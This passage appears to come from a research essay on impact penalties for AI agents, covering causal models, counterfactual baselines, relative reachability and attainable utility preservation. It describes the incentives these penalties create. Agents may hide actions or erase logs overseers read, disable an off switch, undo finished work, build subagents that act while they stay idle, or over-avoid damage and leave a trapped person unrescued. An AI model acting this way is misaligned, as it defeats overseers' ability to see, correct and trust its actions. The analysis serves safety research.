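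Lee and Bareinboim regard this dependence on the model as a strength because it makes the modeller's choices explicit. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, however, Gallow objects that adding or removing an inessential variable can reverse the verdicts of standard theories of this kind, and he proposes a theory whose verdicts don't change in this way.

People who disagree about a model can argue about it, but when an AI agent learns its own model, its penalty depends on what it learns. Training that rewards a low penalty and also shapes the model will favor models that leave out whatever connects the agent to the damage.

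### The chalk as a structural causal model

The chalked cue ball shows how much the modeller decides. Take the earlier shot, with balls of equal mass and the pocket one metre beyond the eight ball. Its equations could be:

- The cue ball has a blue spot = the cue is chalked and strikes the cue ball
- Speed of the cue ball = 2 metres a second if the cue strikes it, otherwise 0
- Speed of the eight ball = speed of the cue ball
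- The eight ball goes in = its speed is at least 0.45 metres a second

Arrows run from the cue ball's speed to the eight ball's speed and from there to the pocket. No arrow leaves the spot, so no path leads from it to the pocket. C2 therefore fails, and the spot is not a cause.

Lee and Bareinboim treat a similar case the same way. A colonel and a sergeant both order soldiers to advance, and the soldiers obey the highest-ranking order. If the equation is "the soldiers advance = the colonel orders it", the sergeant's order is not a cause, because it doesn't appear in the equation. If the modeller had written "the colonel or the sergeant orders it", both orders would be causes.

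C1, C2 and C3 therefore contribute almost nothing to the right verdict on the chalk. The modeller excluded the chalk by writing the third equation without it, which was itself a counterfactual judgement. Halpern and Pass draw an arrow from one variable to another if there is some setting of all the other variables in which changing the first would change the second. So a modeller who leaves out the arrow from the spot is claiming that a change of colour would not have changed the eight ball's speed, whatever the values of the other variables. Hitchcock objected that a chain of processes doesn't contain this information, and the structural model contains it because the modeller put it there.

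The claim about colour agrees with the collision formula, and anyone can check it by playing the shot with clean and spotted balls, so it isn't arbitrary. Once the arrows are drawn, the definitions help with backups and levers, which the arrows alone don't settle, but a designer can't use the definitions to decide which arrows to draw.

Even the missing arrow depends on the model's level of detail. Chalk has mass, and one milligram of it on a 170-gram ball moving at the same speed would make the eight ball leave about three parts in a million faster. A modeller would have to include the chalk to calculate the exact speed, but could ignore it when predicting only whether the ball goes in, because two metres a second is far above the minimum speed needed.

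### The cost of checking causes

Lee and Bareinboim also provide an algorithm for their definition. Let n be the number of variables, d the number of values each can take, k the largest number of arrows leading into any variable, and L the length of the longest path. If k and L stay fixed, the running time grows no faster than n² multiplied by d raised to a power of order kᴸ. Doubling the number of variables then multiplies this limit by four. But with k = 3 and L = 10, kᴸ is 59,049, so this limit alone doesn't show that the algorithm is practical for a model of that shape.

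The algorithm did much better in tests than this limit suggests. Lee and Bareinboim ran it on random models with up to 20 yes-or-no variables, using 50 models for each setting and stopping any run after ten seconds. When no variable had more than three arrows leading into it, the median time for 20 variables was under a second. Programs for the Halpern–Pearl, Beckers–Vennekens and CNESS definitions exceeded the ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. The algorithm's advantage shrank as the number of arrows grew.

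Each of these runs checks a single cause of a single outcome. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to list every Halpern–Pearl cause of an outcome and nothing else. In the worst case it needs about 3ᵃ tests, where *a* is the number of variables from which a path leads to the outcome. For 15 such variables, that is about 14 million tests. The paper tests the method on models with up to 15 variables, barely enough to describe the objects on a kitchen table.

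A designer who can accept estimates can replace the exhaustive search with random sampling, as Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) do in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. Their program holds different sets of variables fixed, changes the possible cause, and averages the results into a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer. They have applied it to a working model trained on millions of data points. The method can miss a dependency that shows up only when a few particular variables are held fixed, and in the worst case, finding one by sampling takes as much computation as the full search.

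### Does a planning agent get counterfactuals for free?

A defender of the repairs can reply that a robot that plans already uses counterfactuals. Before it moves, it predicts what would happen if it fetched the cup carefully, fetched it quickly or did nothing. It will carry out only one of these options, so its other predictions are about things that never happen. Even the original process-based penalty requires the robot to predict the traces of each option. On this view, the original penalty never avoided counterfactuals, so a repair that relies on them gives up no advantage.

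The reply is right about choosing an action. Suppose the polite second robot will fetch the cup carelessly unless the first robot delivers it. The first robot predicts that the vase will stay whole if it fetches carefully and will break if it fetches quickly or does nothing. If the designer penalizes any broken vase by λ, whoever breaks it, these options score 9, 10 − λ and −λ respectively. The robot fetches carefully whenever λ is above 1. It can make this choice without a theory of causation or even a baseline.

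But a penalty on every broken vase also covers the ones the cat breaks, which gives the robot a reason to shut the cat away. To prevent this, the penalty should cover only the damage the robot itself causes. The robot then has to work out which damage it would cause in each future it predicts, and planning alone doesn't give it a way to do that.

One reason is that attribution needs cases a planner would never look at. To show that the robot's movement caused the breakage while a second robot stood ready, C1 required a case in which the first robot keeps still and the second is absent. None of the first robot's options leads to that situation. Urbaniak and colleagues likewise distinguish ordinary prediction, which follows every consequence of a change, from attribution, which holds some of those consequences at their actual values.

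Their main example shows that the two can give different answers. A bank checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she were a man, the bank would check her score and reject her for bad credit. If her score were good, the bank would still reject her without checking it. Someone advising Alice on what to change should tell her that neither change would be enough by itself. But if she asks why the bank rejected her, the answer is her gender, because the bank never checked her score. The Halpern–Pearl definition gives this answer by holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check.

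Accurate predictions are not enough for attribution either. Suppose two robots both reach for the cup, and the one doing the planning has two possible models of the scene. In one model, its own elbow hits the vase first and the other robot's elbow hits nothing. In the other, the roles are reversed. Both models predict that the vase will break if either robot moves and stay whole if neither does. A planner concerned only with the vase has no reason to prefer one model, even though the two attribute the break to different robots. Urbaniak and colleagues warn more generally that many mechanisms can fit the same data and that a more flexible model doesn't remove the ambiguity.

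The reply also leaves out agents that don't plan. Many trained agents learn which actions have earned reward in which situations, without predicting what the actions will lead to, so they have no counterfactuals to reuse.

### Attributing damage afterwards

Attribution is easier after the action is over. If a camera recorded the event, reviewers can see whose elbow hit the vase first. They can also choose variables that fit what happened, including one for who broke the vase. A slow algorithm matters less at this stage because no robot needs the result before it can act.

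A designer could use this in training. After the agent finished its task, a separate system would work out which damage the agent had caused, and the designer would subtract a penalty for that damage from the reward. The agent would not have to compute counterfactuals, so this would work even for agents that don't plan. Nobody appears to have trained an agent with productive actual causation in its penalty, either in this way or by having the agent do the calculation.

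The designer would then be responsible for the counterfactuals and would still have to supply the equations. The review would also cover only damage that had already appeared. If an overloaded shelf collapsed the next day, the agent would not be penalized unless the reviewers had waited for the collapse or predicted it. If they predicted it, they would again be judging actions by their expected consequences.

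## Would a counterfactual penalty escape the objection?

If the repairs need counterfactuals anyway, a designer could stop tracing processes and compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Hitchcock's examples seem to favor this approach. The hexed salt would have dissolved without the spell, so the comparison leaves out the spell, whereas tracing the chain of physical contacts would include the wand.

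But the spell makes no difference in the comparison only because "the salt dissolved" is a loose description. The wand pushes a few grains aside, and those grains then dissolve at slightly different places and times. If the outcome is the exact path of every ion, it would not have occurred without the wand. Similarly, if one butterfly had stayed on its leaf this morning, nearly every air molecule in the garden would now be somewhere else, so the molecules' positions depend on the butterfly in Hall's sense. At this level of detail, a test for dependence rules out as little as a test for connection.

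### Comparing everything

Suppose a penalty counts every variable whose value differs from what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. In a model of the kitchen that contains only the battery, the log and the vase, the careful fetch changes two variables and the quick fetch changes three. These are the same numbers the trace count gave, because without the fetch the log would have stayed blank and the battery would have stayed full. If the model also includes heat and air, both ways of fetching the cup change almost every variable in the room, and a few weeks later they will have changed the weather too.

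Doing nothing still receives zero penalty, so the counterfactual comparison has a built-in exemption for inaction. A similar exemption made a saturated trace count either trivial or paralyzing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes the same dilemma for existing baselines in chaotic environments.

So the filtering in actual proposals comes from the choice of variables and of a distance between outcomes, and the counterfactual itself does none.

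### Coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare a world where someone switches an AI on with one where the attempt fails. To make failure a real possibility, they send the start signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that very occasionally blocks it. They use conditional probabilities for the two cases, but note that a strictly counterfactual comparison may be better.

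A complete description of a world either includes the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe worlds by a long list of coarse variables, perhaps billions of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *v* is a full set of values for these variables, the penalty is

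I = the maximum over all *v* of |P(*v* | on) − P(*v* | off)|.

The paper reports no experiments, but the vase example shows how its formula works. Suppose the vase is the only variable and has a 1 percent chance of breaking if the robot stays off. A quick fetch that is certain to break it has a penalty of 0.99, and a careful fetch that leaves the chance at 1 percent has a penalty of zero. The robot then avoids the quick fetch for any λ above about 1.01.

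The designer has to leave the log off the list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein rule out the AI's own electricity consumption as a variable because it is too directly connected with whether the AI is on. They would allow the consumption of a whole county if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. A log that is blank whenever the robot is off has the same problem as the AI's own consumption. It avoids the penalty because the designer omits it, and the comparison itself gives no way to tell that it is harmless.

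With this formula, a longer list can make it easier for an AI to do damage without a penalty, the opposite of what Armstrong and Levinstein hope for. If the list also includes twenty coin tosses that have nothing to do with the robot, no full set of values has a probability above 2⁻²⁰, so the penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.99 to less than a millionth. Adding up the differences over all *v* and halving the total would bring it back to 0.99. A designer would need one of the "softer" versions of the maximum that the paper allows for.

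Choosing the variables without consulting human values, for example by tracking large objects instead of atoms, can leave a catastrophe with a relatively small penalty. Naiff and Goel repeat a counterexample in which an AI realizes that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

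### Foreseeable effects

Measuring only coarse variables doesn't remove chaos, since small events can change a coarse variable such as the result of an election. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on election day. The voter votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because of eating apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. They argue that this should not count as a high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close election. They would count only changes that someone could have predicted beforehand.

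Armstrong explains in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that the order of the calculation matters. Suppose a storm will hit one of ten towns, each with a 10 percent chance, and the robot's movements reshuffle which one. If the robot first estimates each town's chance with and without its action and then subtracts, the difference is zero for every town, so the calculation ignores the butterfly effect. If it instead estimates how likely the two futures are to differ, the answer is 90 percent, because this calculation includes the butterfly effect.

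In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended this approach with a simple model. Suppose a hurricane occurs if an odd number of events in a very large set happen, and the robot controls one of them. If even one of the others is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50 percent whatever the robot does. Even without a fair coin, if there are a hundred other independent events that each have a 10 percent chance, the robot's choice changes the probability of a hurricane by only 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion.

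Yudkowsky replied that one predictable chain of events is enough to cause trouble. In his example, the AI predicts that its answer to a question will lead a researcher to end a relationship. It then does whatever it can to reunite the couple and keep the world close to the baseline. Christiano's model works for twitches and air currents, but many effects of an answer pass through people, whose reactions are often easier to predict than storms.

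A penalty on foreseeable effects also depends on which variables it measures. Suppose an AI releases a poison that will kill one unknown person in a town of 10,000. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.0001, so a penalty based on the largest change in any one resident's chance would be tiny, even though the expected number of deaths rises by one. Including that total in the measure partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about poisoning people without knowing who they are, but only if the designer thinks to include it.

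The agent can also gain by staying ignorant. Suppose a chemical will either raise or lower the number of fish in a lake by 100, and the agent considers both equally likely. The expected change is zero, so releasing the chemical has no penalty. If the agent tests the chemical first, the expected change becomes either a rise or a fall of 100, so the penalty discourages the test.

*Challenges* recommended comparing probabilities that average over all outside disturbances, but its authors knew of no working penalty that did so in 2021.

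### Relative reachability

Another approach is to measure what an action makes impossible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability ρ(x, y) of state y from state x as γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and γ is a discount of at most 1. (If chance affects the number of steps, the definition uses the best expected value.) If the actual state is *s* and the baseline state is *s*′, the penalty is

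d(*s*, *s*′) = the average over all states y of max(ρ(*s*′, y) − ρ(*s*, y), 0).

In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box irreversibly into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushed it to the side. The researchers scored the safe route as 1 and the unsafe route as 0. An agent without a penalty scored 0, as did an agent with a simpler penalty for making the baseline state unreachable, because either push made that state unreachable and incurred the maximum penalty. Agents with a relative reachability penalty scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the side.

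In the kitchen, suppose the vase is either whole or broken and one log entry is either blank or written, which gives four states. If γ is 1 and everything else is ignored, a robot that does nothing can still reach all four. A robot that breaks the vase can reach only two, so its penalty is 0.5. Writing an entry that the robot can erase has no penalty, because all four states remain reachable. Writing a permanent entry, the kind an overseer would want, rules out two states and so has the same 0.5 penalty as breaking the vase.

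With *k* permanent entries, the penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ for the careful fetch and 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ for the quick one. With three entries, the penalties are 0.875 and 0.9375, which are already too close together for any λ to make the robot fetch carefully. It prefers the careful fetch to the quick one only if λ is above 16, but prefers the careful fetch to doing nothing only if λ is below about 10.3.

The paper suggests giving some states more weight than others, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care more about being able to reach some states than others. Low weights for differences in the log would solve the problem, but those weights would come from people's values.

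### Attainable utility preservation

Turner rejected lists of variables altogether. Impact, he wrote in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, is not about particle positions or object identities but about how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a version for trained agents. The designer supplies extra reward functions, which can be random. Q*ᵢ*(s, a) is the most the agent could earn in the long run under extra reward *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

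I(s, a) = Σ*ᵢ* |Q*ᵢ*(s, a) − Q*ᵢ*(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ*ᵢ* Q*ᵢ*(s, ∅).

The idea is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve the ones its designers care about. In small grid worlds, five random reward functions were enough to avoid side effects. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing earned 1 − λ. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every extra reward to zero and made the penalty equal to 1.

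Suppose each extra reward in the four-state kitchen gives every state a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot can settle in the best state it can reach. The best of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.8 for four states and 0.67 for two, so breaking the vase reduces the reward the robot can get by about a sixth. A permanent log entry reduces it by the same amount, and an erasable one reduces it by almost nothing.

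Adding twenty more yes-or-no variables that the robot can change freely brings the number of states to about four million. Breaking the vase then lowers the average by only about one part in four million, because the robot can almost always find an equally good state with a broken vase. Random rewards can work in large worlds if they give similar states similar values, but then the choice of what counts as similar determines which effects the penalty filters out.

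In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did get the method to work in SafeLife, whose boards have far more states than that. With one random extra reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. This is good evidence that preserving abilities can reduce damage in practice, though SafeLife has nothing like a log that overseers read.

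A log can also affect what the agent can do later. If an entry might lead overseers to switch the agent off, writing the entry changes nearly every Q value. Turner lists concealment among the ways an agent might reduce the penalty, since hiding an action prevents people from reacting to it. He proposes an extra check that penalizes any step that doesn't help with the task, but careful logging usually doesn't help with the task either.

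### Recent versions

Researchers still use attainable utility preservation, but in modified forms. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested a version that penalizes only losses of ability. Their agent walks through a grid of water vats that it can smash to shorten its route. On the simplest board, agents left 3.8 percent of the vats whole without the penalty and 99.5 percent with it.

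On another board, a person was trapped inside a vat. Agents without the penalty freed the person 98.7 percent of the time, but only because the vat was in their way. Agents with the penalty freed the person 0.3 percent of the time, because the penalty discouraged smashing vats even when that was the right thing to do. When Tong and colleagues added a reward based on the trapped person's own prospects, the rate rose to 99.8 percent.

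Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method to language-model agents. They replace the Q values with scores from any set of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks. For each proposed action, they add up how far each overseer's score differs from its score for a safe default. They also adjust λ during use:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α),

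where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 for how badly the last action turned out, α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the steps. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005. In the long run, the average loss then settles at or below 5 percent.

In tests on software repairs, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. The rates of bad outcomes closely matched the targets in both settings. The guarantee requires that the agent end up choosing the default when λ is high, that the default be safe, and that the system observe the losses. Because λ responds only to observed losses, an overloaded shelf that collapses next week would not raise it today.

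Here the overseers decide what is relevant. An overseer who cares about vases but not air currents will score a broken vase very differently from the default, but will score moving air the same as the default. However, the formula adds up differences in both directions, so if an overseer prefers a complete log to the default, that preference increases the penalty for writing one.

### Undoing what the task achieved

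A counterfactual penalty also has problems that come from its baseline. If the baseline is the agent never having acted, the agent can lower its penalty by undoing its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In tests of the case of the vase on the conveyor belt, agents without a penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, while agents with discounted relative reachability and this baseline put the vase back on the belt and scored 0. Arbital describes a far worse case, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths the same.

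The log is a smaller example. It differs from the baseline for as long as it exists, so a robot that has finished its work can lower its penalty by erasing the log.

The stepwise baseline removes these incentives, but it also removes useful ones. *Challenges* gives the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot loses points for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Closing the door saves a vase that would otherwise break, so a measure that counts changes in both directions penalizes closing it too.

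A repair proposed in the same paper would use a causal graph to stop the agent from reversing the consequences of the completed task, such as the rescued vase, while letting it reverse everything else. So far the repair is only theoretical and covers only tasks with a clear goal state, and someone has to draw the graph.

The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. In an off-switch example from Turner and colleagues, an extra reward pays one point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount of 0.996. An agent that disables the switch now can expect 250 points. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch one step later and expect 249. The measured difference is 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. Turner and colleagues fix this by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Without such predictions, their agent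 failed the test.

A counterfactual penalty that uses continued inaction as its baseline fails when inaction would be disastrous, as it would be for an agent driving a car. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent would lose no points for spilling coffee in it.

### Two agents with no impact

The backup-agent problem, which Stuart Armstrong first noticed, is worse when each agent is the other's backup. Suppose two AI systems are told to clear a field of 100 trees, and either will finish the job if the other does nothing. Together they cut down all 100 trees, but a counterfactual penalty counts each system's impact as zero because the field would have been cleared without it.

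Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline has a version of this problem even when there is only one AI. If the start signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the baseline world would soon contain the same AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest ways to make the AI disregard later attempts. They also suggest making AIs indifferent to one another, but they call this a patch and say they haven't proved that no other problems remain.

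Designers can exploit the gap between the impact that a counterfactual penalty measures and the impact an AI actually has. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for a laser that can deflect an asteroid. Alice considers only the case where Bob is off, in which the laser will miss and her answer will have little effect. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both supply correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. This works only if neither finds out that the other is on.

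An agent could also build its own backup. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* points out that an agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing under the stepwise baseline, so once it has built a second agent, it can stay idle while the second agent does anything. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that this defeats every impact measure with that baseline, including the one that uses Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables. If the baseline is instead that the agent never acted, a second agent can still help it avoid a penalty that measures only the first agent's own abilities, but not one that measures the state of the world.

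A process-based penalty handles this case better because a chain of processes runs from the first agent through the second to the damage. A designer could also compare the cleared field with a world in which both systems do nothing. Each system would then have an impact of 100 trees, but the designer would have to know in advance which systems to include.

### Requiring both, or either

Since connection and dependence fail in different cases, a designer might combine them. One penalty would count an effect only if it is a trace of the agent's action and would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Another would count an effect if either condition holds. Nobody appears to have built either kind of penalty.

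Suppose each effect in the table has a description as coarse as "the vase is broken", and the tracker ignores air.

| Effect | Trace? | Depends on the robot? | Counted if both hold | Counted if either holds | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's elbow breaks the vase | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, with a careless second robot standing by | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
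| The cat breaks a vase that the robot dusted | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| The press falls after the robot removes the safety catch | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The robot's log has a new entry | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Requiring both conditions solves the dusting problem. The robot dusts everything for 5 points and gains nothing by shutting the cat away. But it can remove the safety catch without penalty, and it can also break the vase without penalty when a second robot standing by would have broken it anyway. Productive actual causation avoids the vase error because it can also take the second robot out of the comparison, which a simple test against inaction does not do.

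A penalty that accepts either condition covers all three kinds of damage, including the missing catch. But it still counts every unwanted trace, so the robot leaves the vase undusted. It also counts effects that a process-based penalty would have missed. A robot that sounds a fire alarm is penalized for changing who survives, while one that stays silent matches the baseline exactly and receives no penalty for the deaths.

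The table also assumes that someone has listed the effects to look for. Without such a list, a general penalty would also count a whole vase as a change if the vase would otherwise have been broken. With the careless second robot standing by, the careful fetch leaves the vase whole, and that outcome depends on the first robot. If either condition is enough, the careful fetch scores 9 − λ and the quick fetch scores 10 − λ. If both are necessary, neither the untouched whole vase nor the broken one counts, and the scores are 9 and 10. The quick fetch scores higher under both rules, so the robot breaks the vase. A process-based penalty alone would have given 9 and 10 − λ, so adding the counterfactual makes the penalty worse here.

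A vase that the robot lifts off the belt is both a trace of the rescue and a departure from the baseline, so it counts whether the penalty requires both conditions or either one is enough. If the robot puts the vase back and it breaks, the broken vase is still a trace but no longer a departure from the baseline. The robot therefore gains by offsetting the rescue in this way only if the penalty requires both conditions.

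Neither combination excludes the log, because the log is connected to the robot and also depends on it. The same is true of heat, moving air and eventually the weather. More detailed descriptions make the two rules harder to tell apart, and with enough detail both count practically everything in the room. Dusting a vase moves it a fraction of a millimetre, so when the cat knocks it down, its fragments land in slightly different places than they otherwise would. Those exact positions are traces of the dusting and also depend on it.
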